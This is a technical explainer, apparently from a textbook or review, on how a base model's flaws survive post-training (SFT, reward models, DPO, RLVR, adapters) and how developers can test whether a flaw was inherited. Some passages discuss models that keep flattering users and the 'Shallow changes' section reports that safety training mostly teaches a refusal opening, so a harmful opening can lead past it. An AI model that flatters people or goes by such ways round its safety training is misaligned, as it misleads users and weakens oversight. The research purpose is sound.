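Robotics engineers more often correct the action directly, as Johannink and colleagues did. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) froze a policy that imitates human demonstrations and learned an offset to its actions, using a reward based only on success or failure. They used this method to train a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands in the real world.

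Limiting the size of the offset keeps the robot fairly close to the base policy, especially while it is still exploring. This makes training safer, but it also prevents the offset from fully correcting large errors. If the base moves a hand 3 cm left when it should move 3 cm right, and the offset can be at most 2 cm, the hand still moves at least 1 cm left.

Another approach is to train a second policy that proposes a complete action, then average that action with the base's. If both outputs must lie between −1 and 1, averaging can fully correct moderate errors but not extreme ones. When the base outputs 1 and the right action is −1, the best possible average is 0, so half of the error remains.

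Averaging can still work better in practice. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on six simulated tasks, starting from π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. They trained a small policy to imitate the demonstrations, then used its log-probabilities as the reward for further training. With averaging, success at threading rose from 14% to 92%.

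Each robot received a score for how much it failed over the course of training, from 0 (always succeeded) to 5 (never succeeded). Averaging had a lower median score than adding an offset on five of the six tasks, although some of the differences were small. On making coffee, for example, the medians were 0.24 for averaging and 0.94 for adding an offset. Adding an offset did better on threading, with 0.71 against 1.04.

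Scherer and colleagues attribute the result to what the small policy learns. A policy that outputs offsets mostly learns the base's approximation errors, so its probabilities are a poor guide to whether an action resembles the expert's. The policy learns the demonstrated behaviour when it outputs complete actions instead. The advantage of complete actions is specific to rewards learned by imitation. With ordinary success-or-failure rewards, their comparison algorithm did better with added offsets on two tasks, threading and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The imitation reward can also pass on the demonstrators' flaws, since it encourages whatever they did, including any hesitation.

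How well an action correction works also depends on the kinds of mistakes the base makes. Suppose two bases each succeed half the time. The first succeeds on half of its attempts from every starting position, while the second always succeeds from half of the positions and never from the others. If each gets 32 attempts from every position, the first will succeed at least once from almost all of them, and the second from only half. Reinforcement learning can build on the first base's successes, but it has no successes to learn from in the positions where the second base fails.

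*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) found this pattern in real training runs. It measured *reliability*, which is success on a single attempt, and *coverage*, defined as success at least once in many attempts from the same start. Coverage here describes the base's behaviour, but it also limits what the correction data cover when those data come from the base's own attempts. As pretraining continued, coverage peaked and began to fall while reliability was still improving. Later versions of a policy became more dependable from easy starts but lost the occasional successes that earlier versions had from hard ones.

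They then trained residual actions on two versions of the same policy that had similar reliability. The earlier version, which had better coverage, reached a higher success rate with the same amount of practice. It also had the advantage when they retrained policies on each version's own successful attempts. On the threading task, the policy trained on the earlier version's successes succeeded 37% of the time with a single attempt and 89% with 32 attempts, compared with 32% and 81% for the policy trained on the later version's successes.

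A developer who picks the base with the highest success rate may therefore pick one whose remaining failures are harder to correct. But coverage alone doesn't identify the best base. When Sun and colleagues used much earlier versions, which had good coverage but low reliability, the outcome depended on the task and on how much the robot practiced.

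## Post-training a language model stage by stage

Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant in several stages. Each stage uses the model from the previous stage as its base, so a flaw introduced in one stage becomes part of the base for the next.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The loss is $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for each demonstrated response, as in pretraining. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the model gives the better one with probability $p$ while the demonstrators give it with probability $q$. The push on the model's log-odds is then $q-p$. Training settles only when $p=q$, so the base model's preference doesn't affect the end point. If the base model flatters 88% of the time and the demonstrators 10%, enough training on this prompt will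 bring the model's rate down to 10%.

Nothing in this loss keeps the model near the base. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive SFT from an objective with a KL penalty, but the base model's log-probability ends up as a constant in the loss, so it can't affect training. The size and number of training steps limit how far the model moves. Wang and colleagues recommend smaller steps, which in one case raised the model's win rate on an instruction-following test from 15.6% to 21.5% after a later round of DPO.

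SFT is good at correcting strong tendencies that the demonstrations cover. If the base model gives the better answer 1% of the time and the demonstrators always give it, the initial push towards that answer is 0.99. In reinforcement learning, the push from the same starting point is only 0.0099 times the reward gap. But SFT also copies the demonstrators' mistakes, and its effect on prompts unlike the demonstrations depends on how the change generalises.

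### How the base can enter twice

The reward model is usually a language model too. Developers take the base or its SFT version, replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score, and train the resulting model on preferences. The base can therefore affect the final policy through both the reference model and the reward model.

Suppose the base favours a flawed answer over a good one by $b$ in log-odds, and people prefer the good answer by a reward gap of $g$. If the reward model has inherited an error of $e$ in favour of the flawed answer, the log-odds formula gives

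$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{flawed})}{\pi^*(\text{good})}=b+\frac{e-g}{\beta}.$$

In a constructed example, $b=1$, so the base model gives the flawed answer 73% of the time, and $g=0.5$. The table shows how often the tuned model gives the flawed answer.

| Reward model | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate ($e=0$) | 18% | 2% |
| Inherited error ($e=0.75$) | 90% | 97% |

When the reward model inherits the base model's error, tuning makes the flaw worse than it was in the base. Weakening the penalty, which helps when the reward is right, makes it worse still. Unrelated errors in the reward model would offset the base's flaws about as often as they added to them. Errors that both models share always add up, so they are the least likely to be corrected.

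The size of $e$ varies by flaw. It isn't always zero, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical preferences kept some of the differences between their base models. It could be large for the health assistant's dose-unit error, because a reward model built on a base that confuses the units in one language probably can't tell which unit is right in that language.

DPO has no separate reward model, so the base model influences training only through the reference model. If developers use a related language model to label the preferences, that model's errors also influence training through the labels.

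### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The final stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. The checker inherits nothing from the base model, which removes one of the two routes by which the base's flaws can survive. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this stage, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average.

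If every response in a group fails, their scores all equal the group's average, so the standard version learns nothing from that prompt. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time.

Most checkers also test only the final answer. A flattering solution and a plain one get the same reward if both pass, so the reward doesn't discourage flattery.

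| Stage | What plays the part of the base's objective | What holds the model near the base | Flaws likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The pretrained model's probabilities, as a starting point | Small steps and short training | Flaws on prompts unlike the demonstrations |
| Reward-model training | Features inherited from the language model it starts from | Limited preference data | Errors that the labels seldom contradict |
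| Preference optimisation | The reference model's log-probabilities | A KL penalty, or the reference model in DPO's loss | Flaws that the reward ignores or shares, and part of those it opposes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The responses that the model already tends to produce | Learning from its own samples, sometimes with a weak KL penalty | Flaws in answers that pass the check, and errors where right answers are very rare |

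### Staying near the base without a KL penalty

Many RLVR runs use no KL penalty, yet the model often stays fairly close to its base. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes this to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from responses it has just produced. Each update shifts probability among responses that are already fairly likely. SFT can instead pull the model towards text it would almost never have written.

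Let $p$ be the base policy and $C$ the set of correct responses to a prompt. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid C)\big)-\log p(C).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the closest perfect policy is $p(\cdot\mid C)$, the base with its wrong answers removed. Suppose a base solves a problem by a common method 15% of the time and by a rare method 5% of the time. The closest perfect policy uses the common method 75% of the time and the rare one 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base is about 1.6. If SFT instead taught the model to always use a third method, which the base uses once in 10,000 attempts, the divergence would be about 9.2.

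Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent. Ordinary gradient steps may not meet those conditions. If training adjusts each response's score directly, the average change in that score is proportional to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the model's average reward. Common correct responses therefore gain faster than rare ones. In the example, with a single wrong answer, the common method produces about 92% of correct answers by the time the model reaches 90% accuracy. The model can therefore narrow its range of answers while staying near the base.

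To test their explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. As the model learned the new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

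The KL divergence from the base, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the base caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on the distribution the model learns rather than on the training algorithm.

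KL divergence and forgetting may be less closely related than these figures suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Divergence therefore accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The divergence was estimated from 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation.

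Neither study tracked inherited flaws directly. But if average scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, training didn't fix many of the base model's errors there on balance. Whatever preserves a model's skills on prompts outside the new task probably preserves its mistakes there too.

### Low-rank adapters and Q-Adapter

A low-rank adapter limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not necessarily how much behaviour changes. For example, a rank-one change to the output layer could make one word far more likely on almost every prompt. Developers can use adapters at any stage. When they do, the flaws that survive are those the stage would have left anyway, plus any whose correction the adapter can't represent.

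Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Adapter*, freeze the whole language model and train an adapter that outputs a residual Q-function. They start with a model that has already had preference training, such as Llama 3.1, and assume that it is optimal for some unknown reward $r_1$. They want the best policy for $r_1+r_2$, where $r_2$ expresses a new preference. For example, they might teach a helpful model to be harmless as well.

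Residual Q-learning normally starts from the new reward and finds $Q_R$. Li and colleagues run the equation the other way. In text, each token leads to exactly one next state $s'$, so

$$r_2(s,a)=Q_R(s,a)-\gamma V_R(s'),\qquad V_R(s)=\hat\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a)+\omega'\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\lambda}\right).$$

Q-Adapter puts this expression for $r_2$ into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the adapter directly on preferences, without needing to know $r_1$ or train a separate reward model. In experiments with Llama 3.1, it was better than the alternatives both at keeping existing knowledge and at learning the new preferences.

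Freezing the model may suggest a fitted residual, but $r_1$ doesn't appear in the Bradley-Terry formula, so $r_2$ is an added reward. The algebra also connects Q-Adapter to DPO. With no discounting ($\gamma=1$) and $\omega'=\hat\lambda=\beta$, the values $V_R$ cancel when we add up a response's tokens, leaving

$$\sum_t r_2(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the customised policy. This is DPO's reward, so with these settings the two methods have the same optimum and keep the same share of the base's flaws. Q-Adapter suits a developer who wants to supplement a sound model. It isn't designed to repair flaws in $r_1$.

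### Whether reinforcement learning extends what the base can do

If RLVR only reweights answers that the base already gives, it can fix an error only where the base sometimes gets the answer right. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt solves it within $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p=1\%$, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. If training lowers $p$ to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%.

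Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate with 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. Results on code and visual reasoning were similar. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256.

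With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in one benchmark, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at reasoning it could already do, without adding new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, beat the base at every $k$. A weak KL penalty, with a strength of 0.001, didn't preserve the base's range of solutions. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

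One reply was that the training had been too short. The ProRL project trained for longer on more varied tasks, and its developers argued that this did extend what the model could solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, notes that ProRL also periodically reset the reference model. If each reset uses the current policy, the corrections accumulate. After $m$ rounds that each reach their optimum with the same reward, the log-odds are

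$$\log\frac{\pi_m(y_1)}{\pi_m(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\frac{m\,\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

Five rounds of training with resets between them have the same optimum as one round with a fifth of the penalty. Resets therefore weaken the base model's influence on the choice between two answers only when the reward scores them differently.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell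 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked problems that the base had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of these solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of previously solvable ones. When they updated the model only on problems with no successes in the current eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base's on difficult benchmarks. Unlike standard GRPO, this training penalises every response when the whole group fails, so the model can move away from common wrong answers before it finds a right one.

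These results weaken the claim that RLVR can't go beyond the base model, but failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. A refined version of the method gained 10 percentage points on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, or only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point.

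#### Which crossovers are real

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the curves really cross or only appear to because of noise. Of nine public models run with the usual limits on response length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover. The margin was narrow, and the result no longer held after correcting for the number of tests. The length limits also distorted the comparison. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's responses, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

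Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base, but the two with 7 billion did not. One of the smaller models was the ProRL model, which had been trained for longer. It led its base by 11.4 percentage points with one attempt and trailed by 2.1 points with 128 attempts. It never solved 33 problems that the base had solved, but judging by the totals, it solved about 11 that the base had not.

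The problems lost during training show how a flaw can survive it. The base model solved each of two problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the problems that the two smaller models lost, a single wrong answer accounted for more than half of the responses. In about half of these cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

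Yang attributes this to how concentrated the base's errors are. In a constructed example, a base gives the right answer 10% of the time on each of two problems. On the first, its errors are spread evenly over 90 wrong answers. On the second, one wrong answer has 60% and the remaining 30% is spread evenly over 30 others. Training that sharpens the base as well as rewarding correct answers acts like multiplying the base's log-probabilities by a weight greater than one. With a weight of 2 and no reward, the right answer rises to 53% on the first problem and falls to about 3% on the second, so errors that are equally common in the base can become less or more common depending on how concentrated they are.

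In a controlled comparison, Yang trained four GRPO models and one SFT model from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base after roughly 200 attempts per problem, though this crossover was statistically certain for only one of them. At 4,096 attempts, the GRPO models had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base, and the SFT model had solved 24 more. The GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, so they provide little evidence about long training.

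#### The evidence in late 2026

Several other papers from 2026 fit the view that short RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems where a model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement came from better formatting, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) found in four comparisons that the base model could already reach every newly correct answer, and that training also lost between 6 and 24 previously correct ones.

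*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the models' final probabilities rather than their internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that uses a curriculum of problems.

There is good support for the finding that short RLVR on small open models mainly reweights answers the base could already give, and loses a few of them. The broader claim that bases generally overtake their trained versions now looks too strong. *What Broke & Why* describes a team that cancelled a long run after its base solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its trained model solved 19, but it presents this result as decisive only for that team's recipe. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes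 that how severe the limit is depends on the base, the task and the length of training. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning than most of these experiments did, so the results are weak evidence about their models.

A base model's sampled answers are more useful than its average score for predicting which flaws will survive training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) will probably fix an error if the base model gets the answer right fairly often and its wrong answers vary. If one wrong answer dominates, training may make it nearly permanent.

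### Shallow changes

Fine-tuning can clearly change a model's behaviour and yet may change only part of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. They differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. Starting a base model's response with such an opening, without any training, reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%.

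The log-odds formula predicts something similar. If the reward model gives the same low score to every continuation of a harmful opening, the best policy continues exactly as the base model would. A reward that favoured stopping midway would change this, but it seldom applies in on-policy training. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn how to recover from one. Human demonstrators rarely write examples of such recoveries either, so training rarely covers the later parts of a harmful response.

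The study used early models such as Llama 2, and later work suggests that the problem isn't inherent to fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe tokens. Between positions 20 and 100 in the response, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) presents evidence that a model's safety training persists later in a response. Partway through harmful responses, it inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's internal state there. The signal that the content was harmful grew clearer as the response went on. The model may therefore represent the harm internally without acting on it.

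### Reverting changes

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a property they call *elasticity*. Their theory treats training as data compression. Compressing several datasets at once works best when the model favours the largest, and pretraining datasets are far larger than fine-tuning datasets. A small disturbance should therefore damage what the model learned from fine-tuning much more than what it learned from pretraining.

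One experiment compared copies of a model saved at three points during SFT. Earlier copies were trained on the outputs of later ones, and later copies on the outputs of earlier ones. The second method gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This evidence is limited because the loss depends partly on how predictable the target text is, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable text. The later copies had also already passed through the earlier stage, which may have lowered their loss.

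In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started the second round with higher scores, but their scores fell faster. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers. The fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But the second round taught the opposite behaviour directly, so part of the fall may be ordinary learning. The evidence for a return to pretraining would be stronger if training on unrelated data caused the same fall. They acknowledge that their theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and that they haven't tested elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

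*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a model's behaviour can revert while traces of its fine-tuning remain. It reversed the training until each model's behaviour score returned to the base's level, then measured the average log-probability per token of the original fine-tuning data. In one series, the value was −3.000 for the base, −2.893 for a model first fine-tuned for 128 steps and −2.874 for one first fine-tuned for 1,024. Models with more of the original training also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining alone can't explain these traces.

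Conversely, a flaw can disappear from ordinary behaviour but remain easy to bring out. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models with different pretraining looked equally well aligned after fine-tuning when they wrote freely, but one group was still more likely to produce misaligned completions when given prompts designed to draw them out.

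## Testing whether a flaw was inherited

When a fine-tuned model shows a flaw, the base model may already have had it, or fine-tuning may have introduced it. The difference matters because more of the same correction data can reduce an inherited flaw but will usually strengthen one that the data introduced. Finding the flaw in both models doesn't show that it was inherited. People wrote most of the pretraining text and much of the correction data, so a model can pick up the same bias separately from each.

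A developer can swap the base model while keeping the correction data fixed, vary the amount of correction data, and compare the log-odds of the base and tuned models over many pairs of responses. Running the tests in this order makes sense because the log-odds are easy to misread until a swap has shown that the base makes a difference.

### Swapping the base model

To test whether a flaw was inherited, researchers can fine-tune two base models on the same correction data with the same settings, then measure the flaw in both. Apart from chance differences between runs, any difference in the flaw must come from the base models.

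The cleanest swap uses two bases that differ only in the flaw. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made such pairs for image classification in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They trained one model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and another on a copy in which some of the dog pictures had a small yellow square. They then fine-tuned both on new tasks whose pictures contained no yellow squares. When they added the square to test pictures, the model fine-tuned from the altered base misclassified more of them than the other model did.

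They explain this with a linear classifier. If $w$ is its weights and $(x_i,y_i)$ is a training example, the gradient of the loss is

$$\big(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Every update to the weights $w$ is a multiple of some new example $x_i$. If a direction $v$ is at right angles to all the new examples, then $w\cdot v$ never changes, and the classifier stays as sensitive to $v$ as the base was. In deep networks, the planted bias survived reliably when only the last layer was trainable. It survived less strongly when every layer could change, and most of the network designs tested were then fairly resistant to it.

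Language model developers rarely have two base models that differ in one known flaw, so they have to compare whole model families. The mixture-weighted log-ratio may help them find differences worth testing. Christian and colleagues made such comparisons first with public reward models and then with their own.

Four of the ten public models were built on Gemma and six on Llama. Christian and colleagues used 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. On the prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher, by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a ranking drawn at random from the higher group would be above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

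The difference is moderate, but it extends to the highest-scoring tokens, where it would most affect a policy trained on the reward. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama models.

The prompts about the worst thing test whether a model gives certain words high scores whatever the prompt asks. The differences reversed for agency and communion, as they should if the scores reflect values. They didn't reverse for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, so those results may depend more on the models' familiarity with the words than on their values.

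The public models also differed in more than their bases. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion, and their developers used different training data. Christian and colleagues removed the difference in data by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. After about 77,000 preference pairs, the two models still differed in the same direction. The base must account for this gap, though the researchers seem to have trained only one model for each combination of base and data.

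Training moved the models towards each other. It raised the Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". It raised the Llama model's scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

#### Swapping the data as well

Swapping the base model is more informative if the developer also changes the correction data, because the effects of the two can then be compared. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on two feedback datasets with two algorithms, DPO and PPO, giving eight combinations. They asked each model what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to care about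 both.

The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, a dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, made both models more informative than the other dataset did, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout training, whichever dataset and algorithm Murthy and colleagues used.

Under PPO, the two bases did converge on one measure, the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to project. It reached about 0.7 in all four PPO runs, where 1 means all information. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which Christian and colleagues list as built on Llama 3. It may have pulled both bases towards the same balance. A developer who swaps only the policy's base can therefore miss a flaw that enters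 through the reward model.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call this design *cross-tuning*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much to allocate, with and without first mentioning 74%, and compared its answers.

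The researchers then tested whether the models' bias scores grouped better by base model or by instruction data. The *silhouette score* measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter and better separated groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by data and 0.014 for random grouping. The base model mattered more than the data, but 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped heavily. The same pattern appeared in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral made by other developers.

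Some of these biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. One test measures whether a conclusion's believability affects how a model judges a valid argument. The OLMo and T5 bases scored 0.04 and −0.03 on it, while their original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. On this bias and one other, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive even after Itzhak and colleagues exchanged the instruction data. The base therefore influenced the direction of the bias after fine-tuning despite showing little bias itself, which Itzhak and colleagues describe as a latent bias from pretraining. The pattern could also reflect architecture, since the two bases differ in both architecture and pretraining.

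### Varying the amount of correction data

The next test measures how the gap between two bases changes as both receive more correction data. In a constructed example, the gap is 100 before training and falls as follows.

| Preference pairs | Measured gap | Floor of 30 | Plain shrinkage, no floor | Slow decline, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 64 |
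| 60,000 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 38 | 49 |
| 180,000 | 37 | 37 | 17 | 36 |
| 1,800,000 | not measured | 31 | 2 | 19 |

If shrinkage were the only cause, the remaining share would be $k/(n+k)$ and the gap would head towards zero. Choosing $k$ to match the first result predicts a gap of 17 at 180,000 pairs, less than half the measured one. Adding a floor fits every measurement:

$$\text{gap}(n)=30+70\times\frac{20{,}000}{n+20{,}000}.$$

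If this reading is right, more of the same data can remove at most another 7 points. The remaining 30 would have some other cause, such as a lack of relevant comparisons, a correction class that can't represent the difference, or a reward that counts the base twice.

However, a curve with no floor also fits the measurements. The last column uses $100\,(1+n/5{,}000)^{-0.28}$, which comes within 2 points of every measurement. A gap could decline like this if it had many parts and the data covered some much better than others. With ordinary noise, a developer couldn't tell the two curves apart at 180,000 pairs. At 1.8 million, the curve with a floor predicts a gap of 31 and the one without predicts 19, so one much larger run would be more useful than several small ones.

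In Christian and colleagues' own training runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma levelled off partway through a run on 77,000 pairs. But when they compared runs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, about 100,000 pairs or more overcame most of the gap.

The apparent conflict between these results may come from the learning rate, which training programs usually lower as a run proceeds. A model can then stop changing because its updates have become small, even though the data could still correct it. The larger datasets also meant more training. With two passes over the data and 16 pairs per step, 13,000 pairs give about 1,600 steps and 106,000 give about 13,000. Repeating the small dataset for 13,000 steps would show how much of the improvement came from the extra steps.

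A third base, Qwen 2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its difference from Llama didn't narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs, and may have widened slightly. Qwen still differed from both other bases after training on 106,000 pairs. The estimate of 100,000 pairs therefore applies to only one pair of bases and one dimension of values.

Among the public models, a large gap remained between Llama and Gemma versions trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a regulariser, a term in the training loss that preserves the base's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that it may also have preserved the base's values, but they didn't test this. Training the same models with and without the regulariser would show whether it did.

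The developer also has to compare each model with the intended behaviour. Two bases can converge on the same wrong answer, which closes the gap between them without removing the flaw.

### Regressing tuned log-odds on base log-odds

The last test estimates how much of the base's preference carries over. It uses pairs of responses that differ only in the suspected flaw, such as a flattering answer and a plain one of similar length. For each pair $i$, let $b_i$ be the base's log-odds in favour of the flawed response, $t_i$ the tuned model's, and $p_i$ the log-odds with which people choose it. Then fit

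$$t_i=a+s\,b_i+h\,p_i+\text{noise}.$$

The slope $s$ estimates the share of the base model's preference that carries over, $h$ measures the influence of people's choices, and $a$ is any shift common to all pairs.

The earlier formulas predict different slopes for different methods. With an added reward and a KL penalty, the optimum has $s=1$ and $h=1/\beta$. With a fitted residual that leaves a share $\rho$ of the flaw, the tuned log-odds are $\rho\,b_i+(1-\rho)\,p_i$, so the two slopes sum to one. The table shows four constructed pairs with $\rho=0.4$ and $\beta=1$.

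| Pair | Base | People | Fitted residual | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −0.8 | −1 |

People's preferences are the same in pairs A and B, but the base differs by 2 points between them. That difference shrinks to 0.8 points with the fitted residual and stays at 2 with the added reward, so the slopes on the base are 0.4 and 1. A model with a slope of 1 can still improve a lot on the base, as pair D shows, but it keeps the base's preference in full, and the reward has to outweigh it.

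A regression that leaves out people's choices can make a flaw look inherited when it isn't, because a good base model agrees with people on many comparisons. Suppose people's log-odds rise by 0.5 on average for each increase of 1 in the base model's. A tuned model that matched people exactly would then have a slope of 0.5 on the base model's log-odds, even if it had kept nothing from the base model.

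Noise in the estimates of the base's log-odds lowers the measured slope. If the true log-odds have a variance of 4 across pairs and estimating them from sampled answers adds a noise variance of 1, a true slope of 1 will look like 0.8. Computing the probabilities directly from the weights avoids this.

Correlation can't replace the slope either, because it doesn't measure how much of a bias remains after tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found correlations above 0.98 between the biases of pretrained models and those of their instruction-tuned versions, even though tuning had partly reduced the biases. If tuning exactly halved every bias, the correlation would be 1 but the slope would be 0.5.

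### When the fine-tuning data explain more than the base

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran a similar regression and found little inheritance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The tuned model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when they used the pronouns "he" and "him".

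Across occupations, the base model's tendency to link a job with one set of pronouns correlated at 0.43 with the tuned model's accuracy gap between women and men. But women's share of each occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. A 10% increase in that share went with a 6.5% increase in women's recognition rate relative to men's. A reduction in the base model's bias as large as the one a standard debiasing method achieved for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from what inheritance would predict.

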